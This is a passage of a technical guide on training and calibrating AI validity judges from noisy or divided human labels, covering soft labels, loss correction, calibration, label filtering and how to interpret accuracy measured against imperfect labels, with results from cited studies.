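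A small sample often hides a split. If 60% of labellers would accept a solution, three of them will all agree 28% of the time. Estimating the share who would accept it to within ten percentage points would take about 92 labels. Errors in individual vote shares matter less if the judge can average over many similar solutions, which is probably why even three labels helped in Kohli's experiment.

A developer can keep a few unanimous votes from producing a target of exactly 0 or 1 by adding a fraction of an imaginary vote to each verdict before computing the share. With half a vote added to each of two verdicts, three out of three becomes 3.5/4, or 0.875. In Kohli's experiment, adding a third of a vote to each of three verdicts made ten labels almost as good as 100 on KL divergence (0.137 against 0.136). With three labels, the correction made little difference.

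### Showing the model one vote at a time

The developer can also use the spread of votes without computing a soft label. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compares two ways of doing this on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that people sorted into ten categories. The "multipass" method labels each photograph with a different one of its recorded votes on each pass through the data. With multipass, a judge would train on a solution with the votes "valid", "valid" and "invalid" as "valid" twice and "invalid" once in every three passes. The other method draws one of each photograph's votes at random on each pass.

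Training on randomly drawn single votes has the same expected loss as training on vote shares, because the losses on single votes average to the loss on the vote shares. Any difference in the results must therefore come from the training process rather than the training target.

The table gives each model's loss on new photographs, measured against the full set of votes. Lower is better.

| Votes per photograph | Soft labels | One random vote per pass | Multipass |
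|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Using one vote at a time did better in every row, but each figure comes from only five runs. Even when all five favoured the same method, the p-value could not fall below 0.031, and no comparison remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The soft-label loss was also higher with 50 votes than with 25, although more votes should give a better target, so chance variation between runs was probably large. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh used every available vote, drawing votes at random and using soft labels performed equally well over ten runs.

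One possible explanation is that changing the label on every pass stops the model from fitting a badly estimated share too closely. The added randomness is greatest on photographs that people disagree about, where a small sample of votes is also least reliable. The labels have to keep changing, since the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669 when the researchers kept each randomly drawn vote for 50 passes. This fits the results on noisy rewards, where errors that persisted seemed to do more harm than errors redrawn on each pass.

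*Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence that simple methods are enough. The study tested 14 training methods on six datasets covering hate speech, offensiveness, misogyny, sentence pairs, moral sentiment and areas of law. Training on vote shares and treating every label as a separate training example were among the simplest methods and worked best overall. Each clearly beat training on majority verdicts in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure.

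That count overstates the case for soft labels in a judge that must give one verdict, because four of the six measures score how closely a model matches the spread of votes. The other two, accuracy and F1 or two versions of F1, score only the final verdicts. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 is closer to a modern validity judge than the smaller models in the study. On the two verdict measures, training it on vote shares failed to clearly beat training on majority verdicts in six of 12 comparisons, and training on separate labels failed in five.

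With Llama 3, training on separate labels worked better than training on vote shares on two of the datasets, including ChaosNLI. Kurniawan and colleagues tested whether the extra training steps explained this, but training longer on vote shares didn't help. Using separate labels made the ChaosNLI training set 100 times larger. Multipass avoids this increase by using only one label per item on each pass, so it is worth trying if a developer has kept the individual votes.

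### Matching a language-model judge to human votes

A language-model judge can produce a soft verdict without changes to its design. The developer asks for a one-word verdict, reads the probabilities that the next word is "valid" or "invalid", and rescales them to add up to 1. Before special training, these probabilities are usually much more extreme than the split among human labellers.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, fine-tuned language models to match human votes, using the loss

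α × KL + (1 − α) × CE

The KL term compares the judge's prediction with the vote shares, and the CE term is the ordinary loss on the majority verdict. The best results came with α at about 0.8. For a solution with two of three votes for "valid", this is equivalent to training on a target of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1 ≈ 0.73, so the CE term moves the target towards the majority. Chen and colleagues say that the CE term also makes training more stable.

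Most of their items had only a few labels, so the recorded label shares were uncertain. To allow for this, they trained the model on a distribution near each recorded one, choosing the one it currently matched worst. This reduced the final KL slightly on one set of sentence pairs, from 0.25 to 0.23, and more on ratings of summaries, from 0.64 to 0.52.

On another set of sentence pairs, SNLI, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on majority verdicts had a KL of 0.72 and an accuracy of 92.6%. When trained with the new method, it had a KL of 0.31 and an accuracy of 93.0%. Its outputs were much closer to the spread of human votes, but it was hardly more likely to choose the majority verdict. Chen and colleagues didn't calibrate the majority-trained model before comparing the two, so some of the reduction in KL may come just from correcting overconfidence, which can be done without retraining.

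### Calibrating a finished judge

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct overconfidence. It divides the log-odds of the judge's score q, log(q/(1 − q)), by a single number T, chosen to best fit labelled examples that the judge did not train on. With T = 2, a score of 0.98 becomes 0.875 and a score of 0.60 becomes 0.55.

Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, measured how much of the benefit of soft labels comes from this kind of correction. They used 9,553 Instagram comments, each rated by five people as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. All five agreed on only 4.1% of the comments. The table tracks a model trained on majority ratings by its Brier score, the squared distance between its predictions and the vote shares.

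| Step | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to majority ratings | 0.182 | 50% |
| More flexible adjustment, fitted to majority ratings | 0.164 | 58% |
| 12-parameter adjustment, fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on vote shares, then the same adjustment | 0.137 | 70% |

The best possible score was 0.069 rather than 0 because no model can exactly predict a sample of five votes. Temperature scaling, which used no information about how the votes had split, achieved half of the possible improvement. Retraining added only three percentage points to that.

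Calibration also needed very few labels per comment. Fitting the 12-parameter adjustment to one label per comment gave a score of 0.146, almost the same as with five, because the adjustment pools information from thousands of comments. The result generalizes only partly. On datasets about irony and abusive language, temperature scaling achieved 63% and 27% of the possible improvement, respectively, and fitting a larger adjustment to the vote shares gave no further improvement.

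Kohli's results conflict with this less than they seem to, because the two studies mostly measure different things. Bisharat and colleagues measured how closely the model's probabilities matched the votes, which calibration can greatly improve. In Kohli's experiment, label smoothing followed by temperature scaling reduced KL from 0.226 to 0.161, most of the way to the 0.136 that vote shares achieved. The correlation with human uncertainty was still only 0.494. With two verdicts, temperature scaling can't change how the model ranks items by uncertainty, because it moves every score towards or away from 0.5 without changing which scores are closer to it.

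A developer who wants the judge's scores to be right on average should therefore try calibration first. If she wants the judge to identify solutions that people will disagree about, she probably has to train it on the annotators' votes.

### Steering a judge without retraining it

A third approach leaves the judge's parameters alone but changes its internal calculations. A language model processes text in a sequence of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, add a correction to the hidden state at one layer:

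h′ = h + αVa

Here *h* is the original hidden state, *V* holds a small set of directions in which that state can move, *a* sets how far it moves along each one, and *α* scales the correction. A small added component calculates *a* for each item from the hidden state and the judge's initial scores. The later layers then turn the corrected state into new probabilities. Lyu and colleagues train *V* and the added component on individual human ratings.

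They tested the method on 14 benchmarks by measuring the Jensen–Shannon distance between the judge's probabilities and the human ratings. A distance of 0 means a perfect match. The table gives the averages for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge.

| Method | Mean distance from human ratings |
|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.565 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.476 |
| Best calibration method | 0.377 |
| Human-Residual Steering | 0.352 |
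| Fine-tuning on the distribution of ratings | 0.338 |

Steering beat every calibration method on 13 of the 14 benchmarks, but the best calibration method alone achieved 88% of the average improvement. Fine-tuning came closest to the human ratings, but it trained about 10.1 million parameters, while steering trained only 115,000.

Steering also improved the judge's ordering of items. On the 11 benchmarks with ordered ratings, the average correlation between the judge's expected rating and the mean human rating rose from 0.449 to 0.579. The best other method that Lyu and colleagues tested on all 11 benchmarks reached 0.474.

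The method requires access to the model's internals, so it won't work for a judge available only through a company's API. A correction learned for one criterion transferred poorly to others, and some predictions that had been accurate became worse. The developer would need new labels for a new validity criterion, and she should use them to compare steering with calibration before taking on the extra work.

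### When a single verdict is the better target

Soft labels can't remove an error that most labellers share. An output with the subtle flaw that 70% of non-experts miss should score 0. A judge trained on majority votes of five would learn to score it 0.84, and one trained on vote shares would learn to score it 0.70. Training on probabilities of validity calculated from the non-experts' average error rates would lower the score to about 0.50, because these probabilities give more weight to each "invalid" vote.

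Vote shares also include annotators' careless mistakes, so a 10% error rate limits the judge's score for a clearly valid solution to 0.90. Bisharat and colleagues found that their models matched the votes worst on unanimous comments, because a model trained on soft labels rarely becomes nearly certain. This problem could matter more for proofs, where most validity labels are unanimous, than it did in their data, where unanimous comments were rare.

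The benefit is likely to be small when few cases are open. After the audit on the harder problems, only 14 of the developer's 1,000 solutions were still open. Getting ten more labels on each would take only 140 labels and give better vote shares. But 14 examples are probably too few to teach a judge what makes a solution contestable, and the choice of target for the other 986 matters more. She should use the corrected verdict where an expert has settled the case, and a probability of validity where the votes still leave some doubt.

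A judge's calibration has to be checked against the target it was trained on. The usual check compares a judge's confidence with how often it agrees with the majority verdict. If 62% of people accept an output, a judge that gives it a score of 0.62 has predicted the vote perfectly but looks underconfident by this measure. In Kohli's experiment, the average calibration error against majority verdicts was 0.036 for the model trained on them and 0.098 for the one trained on vote shares. Against the votes, the error was 0.090 for the model trained on majority verdicts and 0.031 for the one trained on vote shares.

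### What to do with a score of 0.6

If the developer trained the judge on probabilities of validity and then checked its calibration, a score of 0.6 means that about six in ten solutions with this score are valid. What the user should do depends on the cost of each mistake. If accepting an invalid solution costs A and rejecting a valid one costs R, accepting is the cheaper choice only when the score is above

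A/(A + R)

Suppose a wrong acceptance costs $400 and a wrong rejection costs $100. The cut-off is then 0.8, so the user shouldn't accept the solution based on the judge's output alone. On average, accepting it would cost 0.4 × $400 = $160 and rejecting it would cost 0.6 × $100 = $60. Paying an expert $50 to read it is cheaper than either, provided the expert is almost always right.

If the judge predicts vote shares, a score of 0.6 means about 60% of labels on such outputs would be "valid". If labellers had to choose one verdict, more than 60% of them may find the output acceptable, because some who chose "invalid" may also consider "valid" a reasonable verdict. When the output is really contestable, an expert can add another opinion but can't discover a single true label. The user can report that opinion is divided, or apply a rule chosen in advance, such as accepting only outputs with a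 predicted share of at least 80%.

A vote-share score of 0.6 can also arise when no individual case is contestable. The judge may be unable to tell valid solutions from invalid ones in a group where about 60% are clearly valid and the rest clearly invalid. To find out which is happening, the developer can get two independent labels on each of 100 solutions with scores near 0.6. The two labels will agree about 52% of the time if opinion on every solution is split 60 to 40, and about 82% of the time if every solution has one true label and labellers err 10% of the time. If opinion is split, the developer needs a clearer criterion or a policy for divided opinion. If the judge is failing to separate clear cases, she needs a better judge, and until she has one, an expert should read the solutions that score near 0.6.

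## Filtering, correcting and reweighting noisy labels in training

Nobody rechecks most labels in a large training set, so some wrong ones will remain when training starts. The developer can adjust the loss to account for the errors she expects, look for the labels most likely to be wrong, or use a loss that limits how much any one label can influence the judge.

### Correcting the loss for known error rates

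Loss correction needs the miss rate m and the false-alarm rate f. Write L_v for the ordinary loss on a "valid" label, −log q, and L_i for the loss on an "invalid" label, −log(1 − q). The developer wants replacement losses, V and I, that average out to the loss she would have had with true labels. For valid and invalid solutions in turn, this requires

(1 − f)V + fI = L_v

mV + (1 − m)I = L_i

Solving the two equations gives

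V = ((1 − m)L_v − fL_i)/(1 − m − f)

I = ((1 − f)L_i − mL_v)/(1 − m − f)

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) derived this correction. If m is 0.30 and f is 0.05, an "invalid" label gets a weight of 1.46 on L_i and −0.46 on L_v. A "valid" label gets 1.08 on L_v and −0.08 on L_i. Among 100 similar invalid solutions, about 70 are labeled "invalid" and 30 "valid". The weights on L_v then cancel and the weights on L_i add up to 100, as they would if every label were right.

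The negative weight can let a large model keep lowering its loss by becoming more certain of every recorded label, right or wrong. As q approaches 0, the loss on an "invalid" label falls without limit, because L_v grows and its weight is negative. If the judge treats similar solutions alike, the "valid" labels among them prevent this, but they don't if it can tell every solution apart. The weights also grow as the labels get worse. With m at 0.5 and f at 0.3, the two weights for an "invalid" label are 3.5 and −2.5, so a few labels can dominate training.

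Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, extended this method to any number of classes, called it backward correction and compared it with an alternative, forward correction. Forward correction changes the prediction instead of the loss. The judge gives a solution a probability p of being valid, and the formula m + (1 − m − f)p converts this into the probability that a labeller would write "valid". The ordinary loss then compares the converted probability with the label. If p is 0 and m is 30%, the converted probability is 30%, so the loss on a "valid" label is only 1.2. After training, the developer uses p directly. REALM is a forward correction that learns one reliability rate per labeller during training.

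Patrini and colleagues tested both corrections on film reviews after reversing 5% of the labels in one class and a larger share in the other. The table shows percentage accuracy on a clean test set, averaged over five runs.

| Training | No added errors | 5% and 10% reversed | 5% and 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 86.7 | 85.0 | 58.1 |
| Backward, true rates | 86.7 | 85.7 | 82.1 |
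| Forward, true rates | 86.7 | 85.9 | 80.9 |
| Backward, estimated rates | 87.0 | 85.8 | 77.0 |
| Forward, estimated rates | 87.0 | 85.9 | 73.0 |

The corrections gained less than one point with 5% and 10% of labels reversed, which is close to what a developer might get from screened labellers. The 24-point gain in the last column is probably larger than the benefit over a well-tuned baseline, because unequal errors shift the correct cut-off away from 0.5 and Patrini and colleagues did not test ordinary training with the cut-off moved.

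Natarajan and colleagues also proposed a simpler method, which counts "invalid" labels more heavily than "valid" ones, by a factor of

(1 + m − f)/(1 − m + f)

This factor is 1.67 for the rates above. They treated it as a setting to tune by cross-validation, so a developer can try it without knowing m and f. It puts the boundary between accepting and rejecting in the right place but doesn't correct the probabilities, so a solution that is certainly invalid would still score about 0.20.

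### When the rates are wrong

The next table shows what a judge learns when the true m is 0.30 and f is 0.05, but the developer corrects for a different m.

| True chance of being valid | No correction | Assumed m = 0.20 | Assumed m = 0.30 | Assumed m = 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Assuming 0.20 removes about half of the error for clearly invalid solutions, so a correction that is too small is still better than none. Assuming 0.40 makes the judge reject solutions with up to a 58% chance of being valid. Assuming 0.40 is also riskier with backward correction, because the average corrected loss for solutions with less than a 15% chance of being valid has no minimum, even with unlimited data, and training pushes their scores towards 0 indefinitely. The developer should therefore use the lower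 end of her estimate.

Patrini and colleagues estimated the rates from the noisy labels alone. They trained a model with the ordinary loss and assumed that the examples it was most confident about in each class truly belonged there. For a validity judge, the lowest scores would then estimate m and the highest would estimate 1 − f. This fails if the judge has memorised its labels, because its lowest scores will be near 0 whatever m is. For proofs, the method would also underestimate m, because the most obviously invalid ones contain ordinary flaws, which labellers seldom miss.

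Correcting for labellers' average error rates doesn't fix errors that depend on the content, even when the averages are exact. Labellers miss the misused theorem 70% of the time, but correcting for an average miss rate m of 0.30 lowers the judge's score for such solutions only from 0.70 to 0.62, so the judge still accepts them.

Patrini and colleagues' results were weaker on real errors than on reversed labels. They used a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels and 50,000 more with clean labels. Ordinary training on the million reached 68.9% accuracy, and forward correction reached 69.8%. A model trained only on the 50,000 clean labels reached 75.2%. Their best result, 80.4%, came from training on the million with forward correction and then on the clean labels, but they did not run the same sequence without the correction.

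### Correcting noisy rewards

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* adapts both corrections to a problem-solver whose checker makes mistakes. The backward version replaces each reward R, which is 0 or 1, with

(R − m)/(1 − m − f)

The forward version gives an accepted attempt a weight of f and a rejected one a weight of f − 1, so it requires knowing only f, the rate at which the checker rejects correct attempts. If f is 0.2, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. The checker then accepts 80% of correct attempts, so their average weight is zero, while wrong attempts have a negative average weight. Training therefore makes wrong attempts less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

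The researchers estimated f during training by having a small language model recheck a random share of the rejected attempts. With this estimate, forward correction raised average scores on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected checker, across four models. When the researchers deliberately gave both methods wrong rates, backward correction got worse if the rates were too high, as expected from the arithmetic above, while forward correction hardly changed.

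Both corrections also worked when the checker's mistakes depended on the format of the answer. The false-alarm rate was 5% for some formats and 45% for others, and a model trained on the uncorrected rewards scored 17.6%, below its starting score of 20.3%. Backward and forward correction reached 31.2% and 31.9%. In this test, a given answer always received the same verdict, but a correct solution could still earn its reward if it was written in another format. With Zhu and Kang's wrong reference answers, every attempt at a problem was misjudged, and correction brought no consistent improvement.

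GRPO normally cancels these corrections, because subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation removes any fixed shift or rescaling. The researchers therefore left out the division, and for forward correction they also left out the subtraction. Some of their gains may come from this change rather than the corrections.

The same arithmetic suggests rewards for training a judge by reinforcement learning when m is 0.30 and f is 0.05. On a solution labelled "invalid", the verdict "invalid" should earn 1.46 and "valid" should earn −0.46. On a solution labelled "valid", the verdict "valid" should earn 1.08 and "invalid" should earn −0.08. The difference in reward between the two verdicts is then 1.67 times as large for solutions labelled "invalid", so training no longer favours accepting solutions the judge is unsure about. The developer can still subtract the group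 average, but dividing by each group's standard deviation would make the differences equal again.

### Finding suspect labels

If the developer doesn't know the error rates, she can use a judge's own predictions to look for wrong labels. Confident learning does this before the final training:

1. Divide the labelled solutions into five parts, keeping all solutions to the same problem together. Train a judge on four parts and score the fifth, and repeat until every solution has a score from a judge that never saw its label.
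2. Average the probability of "valid" over the solutions labelled "valid", and the probability of "invalid" over those labelled "invalid". Suppose the averages are 0.85 and 0.75.
3. Flag a solution labelled "valid" if the judge gives "invalid" a probability of at least 0.75, and one labelled "invalid" if the judge gives "valid" at least 0.85.
4. Rank the flagged solutions, starting with those whose recorded label the judge finds least likely.

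Setting a separate threshold for each class compensates for a judge that is generally less confident about one class, as it will be if labellers have missed many flaws.

Small-loss selection filters noisy labels during training. If the developer expects 10% of the labels to be wrong, she computes the loss on every solution in a batch and updates the judge using only the 90% with the smallest losses. She keeps every solution at first, because early losses are a poor guide to which labels are wrong, and gradually lowers the share to 90%. The method depends on models learning common patterns before they memorise individual errors. In a variant called co-teaching, two models each select the examples used to train the other, so that neither keeps reinforcing its own mistakes.

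Both methods have the same weakness, because a high loss means only that the judge and the label disagree. The label may be wrong, or the judge may not yet have learned to assess the solution correctly. A valid proof by an unusual method can have as high a loss as a mislabelled one.

When most labellers miss a flaw, small-loss selection removes the correct labels, which are the only evidence against the wrong ones. For example, if labellers mark 70 of 100 solutions that misuse a theorem "valid" and 30 "invalid", a judge that has learned to score them at 0.70 has a loss of 0.36 on each "valid" label and 1.20 on each "invalid" one. Small-loss selection would drop the 30 correct labels first and keep the 70 wrong ones.

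Small-loss selection has also failed in reinforcement learning. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026), Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 mathematics problems, half of them with wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes. The model averaged 35.5% on six benchmarks after ordinary training, 34.8% when problems were selected at random, and 18.1% with small-loss selection, which was below the 24.8% it scored before training. Yang and colleagues explain that a small loss in this kind of training often means that the model's attempts were all right or all wrong, and such a problem teaches it little.

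### Relabelling or deleting

After a method flags labels, the developer can delete those solutions or pay someone to read them again. Suppose she has 1,000 solutions, each labeled once by a non-expert, and 118 of the labels are wrong. The method flags 150 solutions, 75 of which are mislabeled.

If she deletes all 150, she keeps 850 solutions with 43 wrong labels, an error rate of about 5%. An expert who charges $50 per verdict could relabel the 150 for $7,500. If the expert makes a few mistakes, she keeps all 1,000 solutions with about 50 wrong labels, which is also about 5%.

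Deletion removes 75 correctly labelled solutions that were hard for the judge and 75 mislabelled ones, most of them invalid solutions whose flaws a labeller missed. With corrected labels, the mislabelled solutions are some of the most useful examples she could have, because they show the judge flaws that people miss. Relabelling is therefore usually worth the money if she can afford an expert. If she can't, keeping the flagged labels at a reduced weight loses less information than deleting them.

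The expert should also read a random sample of the unflagged solutions to estimate how many wrong labels the judge has learned to reproduce.

### Choosing examples by agreement

When several people have labelled each solution, one simple way to try to get clean labels is to keep only the solutions with unanimous labels. In *RA-DPO*, Wang, Raeissi and colleagues (2026) tested a similar filter on sexism detection, using English and Spanish social media posts that six people had each labelled as sexist or not. They trained models to prefer the majority label over the opposite one, and compared training on 554 random posts with training on 554 random unanimous ones. The table gives F1 scores for two 3-billion-parameter models.

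| How they chose the 554 posts | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all posts | 0.543 | 0.533 |
| At random from unanimous posts | 0.512 | 0.528 |
| By a reliability score, keeping the original mix of agreement levels | 0.550 | 0.530 |

Choosing unanimous posts did worse on Llama (p = 0.03) and made no significant difference on Qwen. This drop in performance disappeared when the selection kept the original mix of agreement levels, but selecting by reliability score still didn't beat choosing at random. Five comparisons with larger budgets found no statistically significant difference between the two methods.

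Wrong labels lowered F1 less than might be expected. When Wang and colleagues replaced each majority label with the vote of one randomly chosen annotator, 17% of the labels in the random set changed, but F1 fell by only 1.7 points on Llama and 0.4 on Qwen. Training on disputed posts alone was harmful. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.724 to 0.653 after training on 665 posts with three votes on each side.

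These results apply only partly to proofs. Disagreement about sexism often reflects different views, while most disagreement about a proof is probably a slip that an expert can correct, so the size of the penalty could be quite different. But people tend to agree on easy proofs, as the ProcessBench labels showed, so a training set of solutions with unanimous labels would contain too few of the hard cases the judge is meant to handle. A developer who filters by agreement should preserve the original mix of easy and hard proofs.

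Selecting training examples can improve a model just by changing the mix of labels, so the mix is worth checking. Wang and colleagues chose posts on which the untrained model confidently contradicted a label that at least five of the six annotators had given. This raised F1 by about four points over a random choice. But the model's confident errors were nearly all on posts labelled sexist, and random posts with the same mix of labels did just as well.

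### Letting a model rewrite the labels

Yang and colleagues' own method, Online Label Refinement, replaces suspect labels during training without human relabeling. The model attempts each problem several times on every pass, and the method records the most common answer and the share of attempts that gave it. After a few passes, that answer replaces the existing label if its share has been rising and it was the most common answer on more of the earlier passes than any other.

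With half of the answers wrong, the method raised the average score from 35.5% to 41.9% when the wrong answers matched the model's own mistakes, and from 36.1% to 44.9% when they were answers the model would never give. The majority answer was right for more than 90% of the problems the method selected, and dropping either selection condition lowered this share by about 20 percentage points. When 90% of the answers were wrong and matched the model's own mistakes, the method reached only 25.1%, about the same as the untrained model.

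Rewriting labels this way is riskier when training a judge. A mathematics problem has countless wrong answers, so attempts that converge on one number are fairly good evidence that it is right. A judge chooses between only two verdicts, so its attempts can easily converge on the wrong one. On the 100 solutions that misuse a theorem, "valid" would be a stable majority. If its share also rose during training, as it could well do, the method would overwrite the 30 correct labels. The developer can instead use the two conditions to choose which solutions an expert reads, and leave the labels unchanged until the expert has read them.

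A milder version, which *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls label refurbishment, trains on a weighted average of the recorded label and the model's prediction. This doesn't correct for unequal error rates. In the film-review experiment with 5% and 40% of labels reversed, two methods of this type reached 57.8% and 59.0%, compared with 58.1% for the ordinary loss.

### Softening labels where errors cluster

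A developer who knows where label errors tend to occur can soften the labels there and leave the rest unchanged. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did this for judges that mark each step of a solution as correct or incorrect. To label each step, a language model completed the solution eight times from that step, and the step counted as correct if any completion reached the right final answer.

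These labels can place an error too early, because a weak model may fail to finish from a correct step, or too late, because a strong model may repair an error and still reach the right answer. Ding and colleagues checked these labels against the human ones in ProcessBench and found them more accurate on problems that the model usually solved. On those problems, a misplaced error was often only a step or two after the real one.

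They therefore used problems on which the model was confident, and softened the labels on the two steps before the first apparent error. The target for those steps is

min(c/s, 1)

where c is the share of completions from that step that succeed, and s is the share of the model's solutions to the whole problem that succeed. If two of eight completions succeed and the model solves the problem 80% of the time, the target is 0.25/0.8 = 0.31, where the usual rule would give 1. Dividing by s makes labels from weak and strong models more comparable.

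With these training methods, the judge's F1 on ProcessBench rose from 19.9 to 59.1. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters labelled all 101,000 examples in the first training set. After Ding and colleagues added 97,000 examples from two other models, their judge beat one trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels.

The same procedure works for human labels, although the exact formula doesn't, because human labels have no completions to count. The developer can compare a few hundred labels with an expert's, find where the errors tend to occur, and soften only the labels there. For example, if labellers often blame the step after the real error, she can give the step just before the marked one a target between 0 and 1. If most labels of a certain kind are wrong, such as "valid" on solutions that use a particular theorem, an expert should read those solutions.

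### Losses that limit the pull of one label

The ordinary loss has no upper limit, so a confident judge reacts most strongly to the labels that contradict it. Robust losses weaken that reaction. One of them, generalised cross-entropy, is

(1 − q_yᵃ)/a

Here q_y is the probability that the judge assigns to the recorded label, and a is a setting between 0 and 1. The loss is almost the same as the ordinary loss when a is close to 0, and it equals 1 − q_y when a is 1. Each label's gradient with respect to the judge's log-odds is q_yᵃ times its gradient under the ordinary loss. With a = 0.7, a label with q_y = 0.05 has 12% of its ordinary gradient, and one with q_y = 0.5 has 62%.

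This loss needs no error rates, but it assumes that the minority label is wrong. If 95 of 100 similar solutions are labeled "valid", the ordinary loss gives a score of 0.95, and the robust loss with a = 0.7 gives a score above 0.999. That is an improvement if the other five labels are mistakes. On the solutions that misuse a theorem, the score would rise from 0.70 to 0.94, so the judge would become more confident of the wrong verdict. The loss also doesn't move the boundary between accepting and rejecting, so it can't correct unequal error rates. Because it makes scores more extreme, the developer has to recalibrate the judge before using its scores as probabilities.

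Limiting the influence of labels that contradict the judge can also slow learning, because early in training the judge often disagrees with correct labels. Patrini and colleagues found that one bounded loss, the sigmoid loss, stopped improving too soon, and they had to standardise the model's outputs to make it usable. On film reviews with 10% of labels reversed at random, it reached 80.2% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the ordinary loss. With 5% of labels reversed in one class and 40% in the other, it reached 72.8%, well above the ordinary loss's 58.1% but below both corrections. Standardising centres the outputs, which may itself have moved the cut-off in the right direction.

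### What to try first

Before trying any of these methods, the developer needs a clean test set of several hundred randomly chosen, expert-checked solutions that she never filters or trains on. If she removed suspect labels from the test set too, she would remove many of the solutions the judge gets wrong. She should tune settings on one part of the clean set and compare the finished judges on the rest.

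The baseline is ordinary training, stopped before the judge starts to memorise its labels, with the decision cut-off tuned on clean solutions. Tuning the cut-off can help more than extra training. When Wang and colleagues tuned it for their untrained 3-billion-parameter models, F1 rose to 0.604 for Llama and 0.587 for Qwen, both higher than the same models achieved after training on all 5,536 posts with the usual cut-off.

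Next, she should have an expert relabel the most suspect solutions and train again. She should do this before changing the loss because relabelling is the only method here that adds new information about the true labels, and it can correct some errors that depend on the content. Each relabelled batch also improves her estimates of m and f, as long as the expert also reads some solutions chosen at random.

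If the estimated rates clearly differ, she can try forward correction or give "invalid" labels more weight. Either method may help little if the judge's cut-off is already well tuned, but could help more if the judge is trained by reinforcement learning, because its cut-off is harder to adjust after training.

Robust losses are the last option to try, and they make sense mainly when the remaining errors look random and the judge is memorising them. The test solutions on which the old and new judges disagree are the ones to check when deciding whether any change has helped. If there are 40, the new judge must be right on at least 27 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Someone who tries many variants should still expect an occasional one to pass this test by chance.

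## Reading a judge's accuracy against imperfect labels

Suppose the developer's judge matches 91% of the labels on a test set, and two labellers match each other 90% of the time. The judge may still have room to improve, because a judge can agree with labellers more often than they agree with one another. Its true accuracy could be several points above or below 91%, depending on how often the labels are wrong and how often the judge repeats their errors.

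### Does human agreement set a ceiling?

Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović (2016), in *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification*, made this ceiling their main hypothesis. They had 83 native speakers label 1.6 million tweets in 13 languages as negative, neutral or positive, and trained a classifier for each language. They used Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the annotators agreed and how well each classifier matched their labels. The Polish classifier stopped improving after about 150,000 tweets, at an alpha of 0.536, just below the annotators' 0.571.

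That result is consistent with a ceiling set by annotator agreement, but also with a classifier that had learned all it could. In Bulgarian the classifier reached an alpha of 0.378, above the annotators' 0.367, and in German it also exceeded the annotators' 0.344. Mozetič and colleagues reply that an alpha below 0.4 is too low to indicate how hard a task is. But excluding the languages with low agreement also excludes the cases most likely to contradict the hypothesis.

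In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the source of the claim that annotator agreement limits how well a system can perform. They found six papers that stated the claim, none of which cited a source for it, and 20 systems that had scored higher than the annotators' agreement. Some of these counterexamples are weaker than they look, because researchers typically compare a system's F1 with a coefficient such as kappa, and the two are equivalent only when chance agreement is close to zero.

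Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided this problem by using the same measures for people and models. They assigned each simulated item a probability of being labeled positive, and two simulated annotators labeled it at random with that probability. A simple model trained on 1,000 of these labels had an average kappa of 0.35 with the annotators, who had a kappa of 0.16 with each other. The corresponding F1 scores were 0.67 and 0.58.

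The reason is easy to see for a single output. If a share p of labellers would call it valid, two of them agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

If each labeller independently calls an output valid with probability p, a judge that always gives the more common verdict agrees with a labeller with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. This is always at least as high as the rate at which two labellers agree with each other. When p is 80%, the judge agrees with either labeller 80% of the time, but the labellers agree with each other 68% of the time, because either of them can depart from the more common verdict by chance and the judge never does.

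The simulated model also scored above the annotators' agreement in many settings where the two annotators had different thresholds. It scored below their agreement when it lacked information that strongly influenced them. A judge of proofs has the same disadvantage when it doesn't know a theorem that the labellers know. Agreement still helped predict the model's score, which tended to be higher in simulations where the annotators agreed more.

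Models have also exceeded predicted accuracy ceilings in practice. Researchers who classify brain recordings as normal or abnormal had suggested a limit of about 90% on one benchmark, based on how often experts agree. Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues (2024), in *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification*, reported 99.0% on that benchmark. They also used the benchmark to refine their method, so the figure may be optimistic, and they reached only 86.7% on a broader set of recordings. But the suggested limit came from routine clinical work, where experts were probably reading less carefully selected recordings than those in the benchmark.

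*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* reports that its language-model pipeline matched individual experts on 95.7% of annotations, while the experts matched one another on 92.6%.

### One labeller, a majority and the truth

A judge gets a different score against each kind of reference. In the next table, each labeller is wrong 10% of the time, and all errors are independent.

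| Reference | Judge that is right 90% of the time | Judge that is always right |
|---|---|---|
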